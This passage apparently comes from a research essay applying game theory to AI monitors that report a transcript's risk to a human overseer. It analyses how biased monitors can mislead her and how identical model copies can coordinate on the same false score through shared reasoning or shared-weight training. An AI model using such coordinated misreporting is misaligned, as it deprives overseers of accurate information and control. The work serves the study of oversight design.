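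Disagreement doesn't always reduce how much detail a member can report, because differences in opposite directions cancel. With biases of −0.1, 0 and 0.1, the middle member has Dᵢ = 0 and can report at any level of detail, but the outer two are each limited to two intervals.

These counts don't apply directly to A, B and C, because each member in Bhowmik and colleagues' model holds a separate piece of the evidence, while the three monitors have read the same transcript. But the theorem does show that it is disagreement among the members about goals that damages communication within a group.

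### Monitors that share a bias

Now suppose that all three monitors have b = −0.3. Their biases are identical, so each Dᵢ is zero, and they can report to each other in as much detail as they like. The same is true for any other bias they all share, such as −0.9.

Pin's clique leads to the same conclusion after a change of variable. If every member's ideal action is θ + b, we can define aᵢ′ = aᵢ − b. This substitution leaves the differences between members' actions unchanged and turns the payoff into the one in Pin's model, so his proof applies without any other change. Premise 2 therefore holds, and premise 3 holds in the sense that the monitors have the same goals as each other.

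The overseer's bias is zero, and each monitor's bias differs from hers by 0.3. If all three monitors have read the risk as 0.8, they have no reason to mislead each other about it. If the overseer takes scores at face value, each monitor has a reason to tell her 0.5, and she will choose exactly the restriction they want. If she knows about the bias, she can't learn anything from a score that a monitor sends to her alone. Either way, premise 4 fails, although no monitor has lied to another. Comparing their scores won't help her, because no score stands out from the rest.

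Using copies of one model as monitors makes this situation more likely. The copies have the same weights, so they presumably have the same bias on the same task. Running more of them makes the monitors' goals more alike but no closer to the overseer's.

An earlier version of Galeotti and colleagues' paper, *Strategic Information Transmission in Networks* (2009), contains a separate result that points to the same conclusion. They divide the players into two groups, each with its own bias, and let every player send private messages to every other. However far apart the two biases are, there is an equilibrium in which members of the same group are completely truthful with each other. Truthfulness between the groups depends on how far apart the biases are.

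We can apply their formula to three monitors in one group and an overseer in the other, if the overseer has one noisy signal of her own, perhaps from a quick look at the agent's summary. All three monitors can be truthful to her if the gap is at most 1/12, two can if it is at most 1/10, and one can if it is at most 1/8. Above 1/8, none can. With a gap of 0.12, for example, she could get only one truthful report. It is harder to stay truthful to a better-informed receiver, so adding monitors with the same bias doesn't add truthful reports in proportion.

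The overseer may do better if the monitors can't speak to her separately. Suppose she joins Bhowmik and colleagues' complete network as a fourth member, with a signal of her own, and every message goes to everyone. Each monitor with b = −0.3 then has |Dᵢ| = 0.3, because its goal differs only from hers. The limit is 15/2.4, or 6.25, which allows three intervals, with boundaries at about 0.65 and 0.99. She learns little more than whether each monitor's signal is below or above 0.65, but in Crawford and Sobel's model she would learn nothing from such a monitor.

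A public channel discourages lying to the overseer when the lie would also mislead two allies who need the information. Monitors with identical inputs don't need it from each other. If B and C have already read the transcript, A can post a false score publicly and mislead only the overseer. Identical inputs, which seemed to make the monitors trustworthy, therefore remove this restraint on lying.

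### How a trained monitor comes to have a bias

A reward that is slightly off target is enough to make b differ from zero, even if nobody gives the monitor a goal of its own.

Suppose that a company trains a monitor partly on accuracy and partly on whether developers approve of its verdicts. Developers tend to approve when the monitor lets their agent carry on, so each unit of restriction costs the monitor some amount c in lost approvals. If the total reward is

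−(a − θ)² − c × a,

it is highest at a = θ − c/2. With c = 0.6 the best-rewarded restriction is 0.3 too low, which is A's bias. The company may never have intended to reward leniency. A reward for each problem that a monitor flags would produce a bias towards strictness in the same way.

Flawed labels can have the same effect. If a company trains a monitor to match risk labels that understate the risk by 0.1 on average, perfect training produces a monitor whose target is 0.1 too low. If the labels are too high as often as they are too low, and by the same amounts, the errors average out.

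Labels from AI judges carry this danger. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports that judges of code over-reward surface features, such as clean structure and descriptive comments, and underweight defects that can be found only by reasoning about what the code does when it runs. In one case the judge gave a package 4 out of 5 and the human reviewer gave it 2. The paper treats this leniency as systematic error rather than noise. The judge may have misread the code, in which case its signal is at fault and it has no bias in the sense used here. But a monitor trained to reproduce such scores would learn the leniency as its target, and might then report 4 even when it could see the defect.

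Some leanings come from the base model rather than from the reward or the labels. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) finds that the values of reward models, which score another model's outputs during training, differ systematically with the base model used, such as Llama or Gemma. The differences also appeared when the researchers trained their own reward models on different bases and controlled for the source and quantity of the data. Two monitors built on the same base model might therefore lean the same way even if different teams trained them.

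OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) documents a reward signal that favored something its designers hadn't intended. OpenAI trained its models with a reward meant to encourage the style of ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality. It later compared how this reward scored different answers to the same problem. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" tended to score higher than answers without them. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's output but contained 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin".

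The habit spread beyond the Nerdy personality, where OpenAI had rewarded it. As mentions of the creatures rose in training samples with the Nerdy prompt, they rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without it. Some of the models' outputs then went into later training data, which reinforced the habit. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026 and removed the faulty reward, but GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and it had the habit too.

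Goblins are harmless and easy to spot. A reward that slightly favoured reassuring verdicts could spread through a family of monitors in the same way, but it would be much harder to notice because a reassuring risk report looks normal.

### Whether a language model has payoffs at all

One might object that none of this game theory applies, because a language model just produces text and has no preferences for b to describe.

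Some evidence supports the objection. Economists test whether choices could come from someone maximising a single utility function, and researchers have applied such tests to language models. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) recommends treating the results as diagnostics of a trained system, not as proof that the model has a stable utility function. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked six models for numerical judgments of people's preferences about flights, apartments and hotels, and found large inconsistencies that no single utility function could reproduce. This finding supports the objection only weakly, because the models were estimating what other people wanted.

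*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to seven models' choices between pairs of outcomes, in areas such as policy and religion. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices, which suggests that the models' preferences were orderly. As the title indicates, though, these preferences didn't reliably work as incentives for the models' behaviour. A monitor's stated preferences are therefore a poor guide to its behaviour, and how it actually reports is better evidence.

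The strongest evidence that training rewards can stand in for payoffs comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI. The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in its reinforcement learning and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader (the process that scores a model's outputs) rewarded finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies a task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

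A version from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described the grader as rewarding completion, and 9% of the time when they described it as rewarding honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the study, reports a similar pattern in a test where the model faced negative consequences unless it falsified regulatory reports. These versions of o3 had received no safety training, so the percentages are weak evidence about any released monitor. But they show that a model's honesty can depend on what it believes its grader rewards, and that this dependence can grow during training. For such a model, b varies with a belief that all copies of the model would share.

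Højmark and colleagues also point out that a model can earn a high reward without representing the reward at all. The interval results may still apply to such a model, because they need a sender whose reports favour some outcome and adjust to how the receiver reads them. A language model may fail the second condition. If a monitor with fixed weights scores every transcript 0.3 too low, for example, the overseer can measure the error on transcripts whose risk she knows and add 0.3 to every score to correct it. By contrast, Crawford and Sobel's sender would respond to her correction by lowering its reports further.

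Further training can produce that response. Once the overseer starts adding 0.3, restrictions become tighter and developers approve less often. If the company trains the next version of the monitor on those approvals, the lowest scores will earn the most reward, and the new version will score lower than the old one. The overseer's correction will then be too small, even if no version of the monitor had any preferences.

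## Comparing reports when the overseer has not seen the evidence

If a monitor has a bias of −0.3, its report alone gives the overseer no information, even if she knows the bias. But she can learn exactly how risky a transcript is from two such monitors that have both read it, if she combines their scores in the right way. This is the strongest theoretical case for giving several monitors the same input. It doesn't rely on premise 3, because the monitors don't have to share her goals, but they do have to observe the same state so that she can check each report against the others.

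In the models below, every sender knows θ exactly, except where errors are added later. The senders report at the same time, and the overseer then chooses an action between 0 and 1. An equilibrium is *fully revealing* if she learns θ exactly from the reports.

### Rules that make a single lie useless

With three or more monitors, the overseer can adopt the score that most of them report. Suppose that A, B and C all have b = −0.3, that θ = 0.8, and that she adopts any score that at least two of them give. If B and C report 0.8, the overseer will choose 0.8 even if A reports 0.5 or 0. A gains nothing by lying, so truthful reporting is an equilibrium, whatever the size and direction of the biases.

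CAISI averages its reviewers' scores, but an average doesn't have this property because every report moves it. The median has it even when the other reports don't agree exactly. If B reports 0.78 and C reports 0.83, A can't move the median outside that range.

Two monitors can't form a majority against a liar, but if the overseer knows that both are strict, she can keep their reports truthful by acting on the lower one. Meyer, Moreno de Barreda and Nafziger (2019), in *Robustness of full revelation in multisender cheap talk*, trace this rule to Krishna and Morgan. Suppose that θ = 0.5 and the biases are 0.1 and 0.2, so the monitors want actions of 0.6 and 0.7. If one monitor reports 0.5, the other can't raise the overseer's action, because she ignores the higher report. It could lower her action, but that would move it further from what both monitors want. A report of 0.45 would raise the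 first monitor's loss from 0.01 to 0.0225 and the second's from 0.04 to 0.0625.

When the monitors are lenient, the overseer takes the higher report instead. If A and B both have b = −0.3 and θ = 0.8, A's report of 0.5 has no effect as long as B reports 0.8. This rule can't detect a lie that both monitors tell, but neither monitor gains by lying while the other reports truthfully.

Each monitor must report before it sees the other's report. Suppose the monitor with b = 0.1 reports 0.6 when θ = 0.5, and the other monitor sees this before it reports. The second monitor is biased towards 0.7, so it gains nothing by correcting the first report downwards, and the overseer's estimate ends up at 0.6. In *A Model of Expertise* (2001), Krishna and Morgan find that no equilibrium is fully revealing when experts report one after the other. In their model, consulting a second expert never helps if both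 experts are biased in the same direction, but always helps if their biases are opposite. If experts with opposite biases can also rebut each other, full revelation may become possible.

### Opposite biases and the punishment for disagreement

Now let A be strict, with b = 0.2, and B lenient, with b = −0.2. If the overseer took the higher report, A could get its preferred action, and if she took the lower one, B could. She can follow the reports when they agree, but when they differ she knows only that at least one is false, so she needs an action that would have deterred either monitor from lying.

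Suppose that A reports 0.6 and B reports 0.5.

- If θ = 0.5, A has lied. It wants 0.7, and the truth would have given it 0.5. A therefore gains from any action between 0.5 and 0.9.
- If θ = 0.6, B has lied. It wants 0.4, and the truth would have given it 0.6. B therefore gains from any action between 0.2 and 0.6.

Together these ranges cover everything between 0.2 and 0.9, so her action has to be at most 0.2 or at least 0.9. If the reports are the other way round, with A at 0.5 and B at 0.6, she can choose any action from 0.5 to 0.6, because a monitor that lied in that direction would have hurt its own interest.

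Ambrus and Takahashi (2008), in *Multi-sender cheap talk with restricted state spaces*, prove that this test is general. A fully revealing equilibrium exists exactly when, for every pair of conflicting reports, some available action would leave neither possible liar better off.

A disagreement of 0.1 thus has to end with the agent almost free or almost shut down. In equilibrium the overseer also has to consider that action the best one. When the monitors have told her 0.5 and 0.6, she must therefore believe that the risk is at most 0.2 or at least 0.9, and so that both have lied. The theory permits this because honest monitors never disagree in this model, so Bayes' rule doesn't determine what she should believe if they do. Battaglini (1999), in a draft of *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, considers such beliefs ad hoc and the equilibria implausible. He also points out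 that truthful reports would be much easier to get if the receiver could commit to her responses in advance. An overseer who writes the punishment into software and lets the software carry it out doesn't need to hold such beliefs.

The punishment also requires a wide enough range of actions. According to Ambrus and Takahashi, full revelation is always possible if the sizes of the two biases add up to no more than half the range of the state. Battaglini shows that full revelation is impossible beyond that point for opposite biases on a single scale. On a scale from 0 to 1, the limit is 0.5, so biases of 0.2 and −0.2 are within it because their sizes add up to 0.4, but 0.3 and −0.3 exceed it because theirs add up to 0.6. If A reports 0.55 and B reports 0.45 with those larger biases, no action between 0 and 1 deters both from lying, because A would gain from any action above 0.45 if B's report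 were true, and B would gain from any action below 0.55 if A's were true. On an unlimited scale, the overseer could always find an action extreme enough to deter both.

### Giving each monitor a separate issue

The overseer often has to decide more than one thing. Suppose she has to limit the agent's access to both files and the network. Monitor A wants looser file limits than she does but agrees with her about the network, while monitor B agrees with her about files but wants looser network limits. She can follow A on the network, follow B on files, and ignore everything else they say. Each monitor then influences only the limit on which it agrees with her. The published version of *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Battaglini, 2002) shows that with more than one issue and more than one sender, full revelation is possible in almost all cases, however large the conflict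 of interest.

The conflicts don't have to line up with the issues. Let A's bias be −0.3 on files and 0.3 on the network, and B's be 0.3 on both. Each monitor is now biased on both issues, but A's biases cancel in the sum of the two limits, and B's cancel in the difference between them. The overseer can ask A only for the sum and B only for the difference, and then work out both limits. If A misstates the sum, it moves both limits by the same amount e, and its loss is

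(e + 0.3)² + (e − 0.3)² = 2e² + 0.18,

which is smallest when e = 0. The same calculation makes B honest about the difference. The method fails only when the two biases lie along the same line, because then there is no second direction to use.

This arrangement needs no punishments, because any sum and any difference together identify some pair of limits. For the same reason, it still works if there is a small chance that one monitor has observed the wrong state. Battaglini also proves in his draft that with quadratic losses like these, truthful reporting is the only equilibrium between the two senders once the receiver has fixed her rule.

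Battaglini's method assumes that the limits can take any value. Ambrus and Takahashi give the example of a policymaker who divides a fixed budget between education, the military and healthcare. A left-wing analyst wants to spend more on education than the policymaker does, and a right-wing analyst wants to spend more on the military. Battaglini's method would have her follow the right-wing analyst on education and the left-wing analyst on the military, but their figures might add up to more than the budget. She would then know that someone had lied, and would again need a response that deters both analysts from lying.

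Ambrus and Takahashi find that when biases are very large and the set of choices is bounded, full revelation requires a choice that is the worst for both senders. If both monitors want tighter limits on files and on the network, the overseer can respond to any disagreement by imposing no limits, which is the worst choice for both. In the sum-and-difference example, the monitors' worst choices differ, and no fully revealing equilibrium exists once either monitor's bias exceeds 0.5 on both issues.

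### What the overseer has to know about the biases

Most of these rules depend on the direction of each monitor's bias, and a wrong guess can lead to a large error. Suppose the overseer takes the lower report because she believes that both monitors are strict, but A is lenient, with b = −0.3. When θ = 0.8, A reports 0.5 and she chooses 0.5, the choice A's bias favors. Letting A decide would have been no worse for her.

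Meyer and colleagues analyse a receiver who is unsure about both the directions and the sizes of the biases, and who can't rule out very large ones. She can get full revelation exactly when she could get it for every pair of directions she considers possible. On a single scale from 0 to 1, she must therefore know that both monitors are biased in the same direction, and which direction that is, but not how strongly. If one of them might be biased the other way, no rule achieves full revelation. An overseer who has good evidence that all her monitors are biased towards leniency is therefore better placed than one who merely suspects that each is biased in some direction.

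They also address the worry about extreme punishments. Whenever full revelation is possible in their setting, a proportionate rule achieves it, so small discrepancies between the reports change the action only slightly. The lower-report rule is a simple example. If the reports are 0.50 and 0.52, it uses 0.50. Their general rule, the min rule, extends this to several issues.

Proportionate punishment isn't always enough. Ambrus and Takahashi show that if the possible choices form a two-dimensional shape with a smooth edge, such as a disc, no proportionate rule gives full revelation, however small the biases are, unless they point in exactly the same direction. This is consistent with the positive result of Meyer and colleagues, because on a disc very large biases in different directions rule out full revelation under any rule.

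### When honest monitors disagree

So far, disagreement has been proof that a monitor lied, but real monitors often disagree. The three reviewer models at Agents4Science scored the same papers very differently, and nobody took this as proof of lying. Once honest monitors can disagree, Bayes' rule determines what the overseer should believe when they do, so she can't simply adopt whatever beliefs would justify punishing them.

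Battaglini's draft tests the equilibria by giving each sender a small chance of unknowingly observing a random state instead of the true one. On a single scale, this change eliminates every equilibrium in which both senders report truthfully. If both biases are large enough, it eliminates every fully revealing equilibrium.

The lower-report rule can fail when the overseer has not seen the evidence. If two strict monitors report 0.5 and 0.6 and are equally prone to error, the overseer's best action is about 0.55, not the lower report of 0.5. A monitor with b = 0.1 that sees 0.5 can then exaggerate to its advantage. If the other reports 0.5, it can get 0.55 by reporting 0.6, or the 0.6 it wants by reporting 0.7.

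Committing in advance to the lower-report rule would stop the overseer from moving to 0.55, but it wouldn't make the monitors truthful. If the other monitor reports 0.5, exaggerating makes no difference. But if the other monitor has misread the transcript and reports 0.9, the overseer adopts 0.6 from a monitor that reported 0.6, and 0.5 from one that reported 0.5. Exaggerating usually has no effect, but it helps the monitor when the other makes this kind of mistake, so even a small chance of error is a reason to exaggerate.

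Ambrus and Lu (2013) show in *Almost Fully Revealing Cheap Talk with Imperfectly Informed Senders* that an overseer can still come close to full revelation if the range of possible states is large compared with the senders' biases. They divide the range into many small cells and ask each sender for a different part of the cell's label. Each part reveals little about the state by itself, but the two together identify the cell.

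We can build a small version with remainders. Divide the scale from 0 to 1 into 90 cells, numbered from 0 to 89. Monitor A reports the remainder when the cell's number is divided by 9, and monitor B reports the remainder when it is divided by 10. Each pair of remainders fits exactly one cell. For cell 47, A reports 2 and B reports 7. If A reports 3 instead, the overseer infers cell 57, the only cell that fits 3 and 7. Any lie by A moves her estimate by at least ten cells, or 0.11, and any lie by B moves it by at least nine, or 0.10. A monitor with a bias of 0.04 does better to tell the truth, because any lie would overshoot its target by too much.

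The overseer therefore learns which of 90 cells θ is in, whereas a single monitor with that bias could convey only which of four intervals it is in. This still holds if there is a small chance that one monitor has seen a random state, because no pair of remainders is contradictory and each monitor strictly prefers to report the truth. With biases of 0.3, however, the jumps would have to be at least 0.6, which is too large to fit on a scale from 0 to 1.

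Slight differences in how the monitors read the same transcript are a bigger problem. If θ lies near the boundary between cells 47 and 48, A may place it in 47 and B in 48. A then reports 2, B reports 8, and the overseer infers cell 38, which is off by about 0.1 although both monitors were honest and almost right. Ambrus and Lu note that monitors whose readings fall near a boundary may therefore depart from the scheme, and that the damage can spread to states far from the boundary. They get positive results for this kind of error by adding an impartial mediator or, under stricter assumptions, a second round of messages. AI monitors' errors are probably more like these than like rare random readings, so the simple version of the scheme would be hard to use.

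More senders can make up for large biases. Rubanov (2025), in *Asymptotic full revelation in cheap talk with many senders*, constructs an equilibrium that approaches full revelation exponentially fast as the number of senders grows. The biases can have any sign and be as large as the range of states. The equilibrium still works if readings are occasionally random, and if each sender can send only two types of message, such as "flag" and "don't flag". This is the most encouraging of the results for an overseer who can run many monitors cheaply, but like the others, it doesn't show that the monitors will play the good equilibrium.

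### If larger lies cost more

A report is harder to falsify than cheap talk if, for example, the monitor has to support it with passages from the transcript. *Competition in Signaling* (Vaccari, 2021) studies two senders with opposite interests who observe the same state and incur a penalty that grows with the size of the lie. The receiver chooses between two actions, such as letting an agent continue or shutting it down.

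Fully revealing equilibria exist in this model too, but Vaccari rejects them because they again depend on implausible beliefs. In the equilibria he considers plausible, each sender sometimes reports the truth and sometimes exaggerates, and the receiver learns the state only with some probability. Both senders are always truthful when the state is extreme enough, so the lies occur in the middle of the range, where the choice between the two actions is close.

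In *A Case for Competition in Information Provision*, Sanesi and Vaccari (2026) use the same framework to find that a second, oppositely biased source improves the receiver's decisions if that source has a strong enough disincentive to lie. Such a source makes few false claims, and its presence limits the first source's ability to mislead. But a sufficiently sceptical receiver can learn almost everything from a single source and do better than with two. Sanesi and Vaccari reach their favourable comparison by using the same criterion to select the equilibrium with one source and with two. This suggests that adding a second monitor helps most when that monitor has a strong disincentive to lie.

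### How people do in the laboratory

Two experiments have tested whether people reach these equilibria. Both focus on Battaglini's method with two issues.

Vespa and Wilson (2016), in *Communication with multiple senders*, recruited 249 students at New York University. In each round, the computer picked one of 360 points on each of two circles, which makes 129,600 possible states. Two senders saw both points and each recommended a point on each circle to a receiver, who made the final choice. Receivers earned $20 for an exact match and $8 less for every 45 degrees of error, down to a minimum of $5. Senders had the same payment scheme but different ideal points, and everyone knew how those differed from the receiver's. Vespa and Wilson used circles so that no pair of recommendations could point to an impossible state, which gave full revelation its best chance.

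They compared three arrangements of the biases. In the easiest, each sender agreed with the receiver on one circle and was biased by 60 degrees on the other. The other two rotated the biases so that each sender was biased on both circles. The last column below shows how close receivers came to the truth, where 0% is what they would achieve without information and 100% is an exact match.

| Arrangement | First sender's bias on each circle | Second sender's bias on each circle | Choices exactly right | Closeness to the truth |
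|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each sender biased on one circle | 0°, 60° | 60°, 0° | 23% | 77% |
| Partly rotated | −30°, 50° | 50°, 30° | 0.2% | 57% |
| Fully rotated | −45°, 45° | 45°, 45° | 0% | 40% |

An exact match in just under a quarter of choices is impressive with so many possible states. But receivers matched exactly only once across the two rotated arrangements, which in theory contain the same information.

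In all three arrangements, senders tended to exaggerate in the direction of their own bias, but they were only part of the problem, because a receiver can undo this exaggeration. In the fully rotated case, suppose the true points are 100° and 200°. The first sender exaggerates by 60° on each circle and recommends 40° and 260°, while the second exaggerates by 30° and recommends 130° and 230°. The first sender's exaggerations cancel when its two recommendations are added, which gives the true sum of 300°. The second sender's cancel when one recommendation is subtracted from the other, which gives the true difference of 100°. A receiver who combines the sum and the difference gets exactly 100° and 200°.

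Real receivers treated the circles as separate problems. When the senders' biases pointed in opposite directions, receivers took a weighted average of the two recommendations, which could give 85° on the first circle here. When the biases pointed the same way, they commonly started from the less exaggerated recommendation and subtracted a fixed amount. Vespa and Wilson estimated that receivers made essentially no use of either circle to correct the other, and they attribute most of the loss in the rotated arrangements to this failure. A computer program wouldn't make this mistake, but it would still need to know the biases, which the experimenters told every receiver.

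*Experimental Implementations and Robustness of Fully Revealing Equilibria in Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Lai, Lim and Wang, 2014) used a much simpler problem. The state combined left or right with up or down, so a receiver who guessed at random would be right 25% of the time. At National Taiwan University, 492 participants each played one of eight versions for 50 rounds in fixed roles. The figures below come from the last 30 rounds.

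In the main version, receivers identified the state 48% of the time with two senders and 39% with one. Adding a second sender helped much more when each sender's favourite action always matched the receiver's on one of the two dimensions. Receivers were then right 73% of the time with two senders and 45% with one. Some states in the main version lacked this overlap, and senders often recommended their own favourite action in those states. In one of them, the first sender did so 47% of the time and recommended the receiver's best action only 26% of the time.

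Lai and colleagues then let each sender speak about only one dimension, left or right for the first and up or down for the second. Payoffs stayed the same, but receivers' success rose from 48% to 84%. The senders could no longer contradict each other, so receivers didn't have to interpret contradictions and senders couldn't hope to benefit from the confusion. An overseer can copy this by asking each monitor one narrow question instead of its opinion on everything.

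The advantage weakened when Lai and colleagues removed one of the four states, "right and down". If the first sender said "right" and the second said "down", the receiver now knew that one of them had lied. To deter such lies, she would have to choose "left and up" at least four times out of five, as though both had lied. Receivers instead assumed, more plausibly, that one report was true, so a sender could gain by lying. In the state "right and up", for example, the second sender earned 20 points if the receiver learned the truth but 60 if she chose "left and down". People are evidently reluctant to punish lying as the theory requires, at least when the punishment also hurts them.

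Neither experiment shows how AI monitors would behave. Vespa and Wilson note that in earlier experiments with a single sender, people told the truth more often than theory predicts. Some of the honesty in these results may therefore come from a reluctance to lie that a monitor might not have.

### Why the truthful equilibrium may not be the one played

The case for redundancy rests on the assumption that each monitor chooses its report alone and expects the others to be truthful. If the others do report truthfully, lying leaves a monitor neither better nor worse off under the majority, median and lower-report rules.

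In the example of A, B and C with b = −0.3 and θ = 0.8, suppose the overseer always follows the median. Each monitor's preferred choice is 0.5. If B and C both report 0.8, she chooses 0.8 whether A reports 0.8 or 0.5. If B reports 0.8 but C reports 0.6, she chooses 0.8 when A tells the truth and 0.6, which is closer to 0.5, when A reports 0.5. Reporting 0.5 is never worse for A than telling the truth and is sometimes better. The same is true for B and C. If all three reason this way, they all report 0.5 without having to communicate or plan. The median is then 0.5, and none of them would gain by changing its report.

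The lower-report rule has a similar weakness. With θ = 0.5 and biases of 0.1 and 0.2, the monitors can safely report 0.6 and 0.7, the actions they want. The overseer then chooses 0.6, which is at least the action the less biased monitor prefers. In a related criticism, Battaglini observes in his draft that two experts with similar biases could agree beforehand to shift their reports, and neither could lose by doing so.

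The overseer could make a monitor strictly worse off for lying by shutting the agent down whenever the three scores differ. If B and C report 0.8, A would lose by reporting anything else. But this rule rewards matching the others whether or not their reports are true, so if B and C report 0.5, A has to report 0.5 as well.

The sum-and-difference rule avoids this problem because each monitor does best by reporting the truth, whatever the other one reports. But the rule requires two monitors whose biases point in different directions, and copies of one model presumably have the same bias.

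## Why copies of one model do not check each other as separate witnesses do

An equilibrium guarantees only that no monitor gains by lying alone. Copies of one model can hardly lie alone, because with the same weights, prompt and transcript they produce the same report, apart from random variation. When one copy lies, the others tell the same lie, so no truthful majority remains to expose it.

Suppose A, B and C are copies with a bias of b = 0.1, θ = 0.5, and the overseer has committed to using any score that at least two of them report. Each copy's preferred restriction is then 0.6.

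| Reports | Restriction | Loss to each copy | Loss to the overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three report 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0 |
| One reports 0.6, two report 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0 |
| All three report 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.01 |

The top and bottom rows are both equilibria, because one monitor can't change the result when the other two agree. Three separate monitors might stay in the top row, since a monitor that lies alone only moves them to the middle row, where it gains nothing. Exact copies can only all tell the truth or all add 0.1, and they prefer to add 0.1. The truthful equilibrium doesn't prevent this, because it only deters a monitor from lying alone.

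### What the overseer can learn if she expects this

An overseer who knows the bias might stop accepting the majority score as reported. The following result is derived from Crawford and Sobel's model, but they do not state it.

Exact copies that have read the same θ all send the same message m. However the overseer combines their three reports, her restriction depends only on m. The copies also have the same bias, so they agree on which m is best for them. This is Crawford and Sobel's game with one informed sender. The overseer's planned response to disagreement kept separate monitors honest, but it has no effect on copies because they never disagree.

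With b = 0.1, the number of intervals N must satisfy N(N − 1) < 5, so there can be at most two. The boundary between them is at 0.3, and the overseer chooses 0.15 or 0.65. Her expected squared error is about 0.031, whereas three separate monitors with the same bias could in theory tell her θ exactly. Thirty copies would leave her with the same two intervals. She would do better to commit to the majority score, because the copies would then give her θ + 0.1 and her squared error would stay below 0.01.

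Asking each copy a different question doesn't restore the check. In the 90-cell scheme built on Ambrus and Lu's idea, A reports the remainder when the cell number is divided by 9, and B reports the remainder when it is divided by 10. If θ is in the middle of cell 47 and both monitors have a bias of 0.04, they would most like her to infer cell 51. The true remainders are 2 and 7, and those of cell 51 are 6 and 1. If only A reports cell 51's remainder, she infers cell 87, and if only B does, she infers cell 11. Neither would therefore lie alone, but if both lie, she infers cell 51.

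A and B can do this without communicating. Each only has to answer as though the risk were 0.04 higher, and two copies that follow the same rule will both do so. Because one set of weights determines both answers, together they amount to a longer message from a single sender, and Crawford and Sobel's limit doesn't depend on the message's length.

### Would copies choose the joint lie?

If the model reports truthfully, every copy does, so responding alike doesn't make copies dishonest. The derivation assumes that the copies settle on the common report that suits them best, which they could reach by reasoning or through training.

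The reasoning route goes back to Douglas Hofstadter's idea of superrationality, which he illustrated with the Prisoner's Dilemma. In one version of this game, two players get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each player therefore gets more by defecting, whatever the other does. Hofstadter's superrational players assume that they will all reason to the same choice, so they compare only the 3 points from mutual cooperation with the 1 from mutual defection, and cooperate.

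Philosophers disagree about whether this is sound. Under evidential decision theory, a player's own choice is evidence about what a similar player will choose, while under causal decision theory the correlation is irrelevant unless one choice causes the other. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde et al., 2026) turns the evidential reasoning into an equilibrium concept with a similarity score s, the chance that when one agent changes strategy, another will make the same change. The concept reduces to the ordinary equilibrium at s = 0. At s = 1, agents have to play whatever is best for all of them when they all do the same thing, which for A, B and C means adding 0.1.

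We can apply the concept to the values in between. If A considers switching from 0.5 to 0.6 under the majority rule, it succeeds if at least one of the other two switches with it. Its expected gain is

0.01 × (1 − (1 − s)²),

which is positive for any s above zero. Truthful reporting therefore stops being stable as soon as the monitors see themselves as even slightly similar. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that Kundu and colleagues use, by contrast, full cooperation becomes the only equilibrium once s exceeds 1/2. The monitors need less similarity because a failed lie costs them nothing under the majority rule. If the overseer fined a monitor 0.01 for being outvoted, truth would be stable up to s ≈ 0.29, and a fine of 0.09 would raise the limit to about 0.68. No fine works at s = 1, because an exact copy is never outvoted.

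Some language models do reason this way. Kundu and colleagues had nine models play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma and told them how similar they were to the other player, from 0% to 100%. Six of the nine always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% similarity, in 70% of its answers, and never cooperated at higher levels. In their written reasoning, the models mainly cited their own payoffs and seldom the common good, so most of them seem to have cooperated because they expected it to raise their own payoffs.

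This experiment had no overseer to deceive, and similarity produced much less cooperation in a game with more than two players. The results show that many models can find the argument for acting together when someone tells them how similar they are, but not that monitors will use it unprompted. The tendency might grow, though, because Kundu and colleagues cite Anthropic's evaluations of Claude Opus 4.7, in which more capable models viewed evidential decision theory more favourably.

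### Training with shared weights

Training can select the joint lie even if no copy thinks about the others. Suppose again that θ = 0.5, and that the overseer discourages lies by shutting the agent down (a restriction of 1) whenever the three scores differ. Suppose also that a company rewards each monitor for bringing the restriction close to θ + 0.1.

If the monitors have separate weights and the company trains A while B and C report the true value of 0.5, switching from 0.5 to 0.6 raises A's loss from 0.01 to 0.16, so training pushes A back to 0.5. If all three share one set of weights, an update that adds e to A's report also adds e to the other two. The reports still match, so the penalty for disagreement stays at zero. Each copy's loss is then (0.1 − e)², which falls steadily until e = 0.1, and training ends with all three falsely reporting 0.6.

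This happens only if the reward depends on what the overseer does. A company that scores each report against a known correct answer does not create this incentive.

In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022) show the same effect by training small neural networks. They avoid the dispute between decision theories by asking which policies two designers would choose for agents that each see one number measuring how different the two policies are. In their simplest example, an agent cooperates if this number is at or below its threshold. The number is the gap between the two agents' thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1. With the payoffs above and both thresholds at 1, both agents always cooperate. If one designer lowers her threshold to 0.9, her agent cooperates 80% of the time and the other agent 90%. Her payoff falls from 3 to 2.9 because making her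 agent less cooperative also makes it less similar to the other agent, and she loses more from the reduced similarity than she gains from cooperating less.

Oesterheld and colleagues then tested whether networks could learn this in a more complex Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player gets −1 if both fully cooperate and −5 if both defect. When two networks took turns learning to respond to each other, all 26 runs ended at or close to mutual defection. In another 28 runs, they first trained each network to do well against a copy of itself and against random opponents. In 26 of these, the networks stayed partly cooperative when later trained against each other, and the average payoff over all 28 runs was about −2.8.

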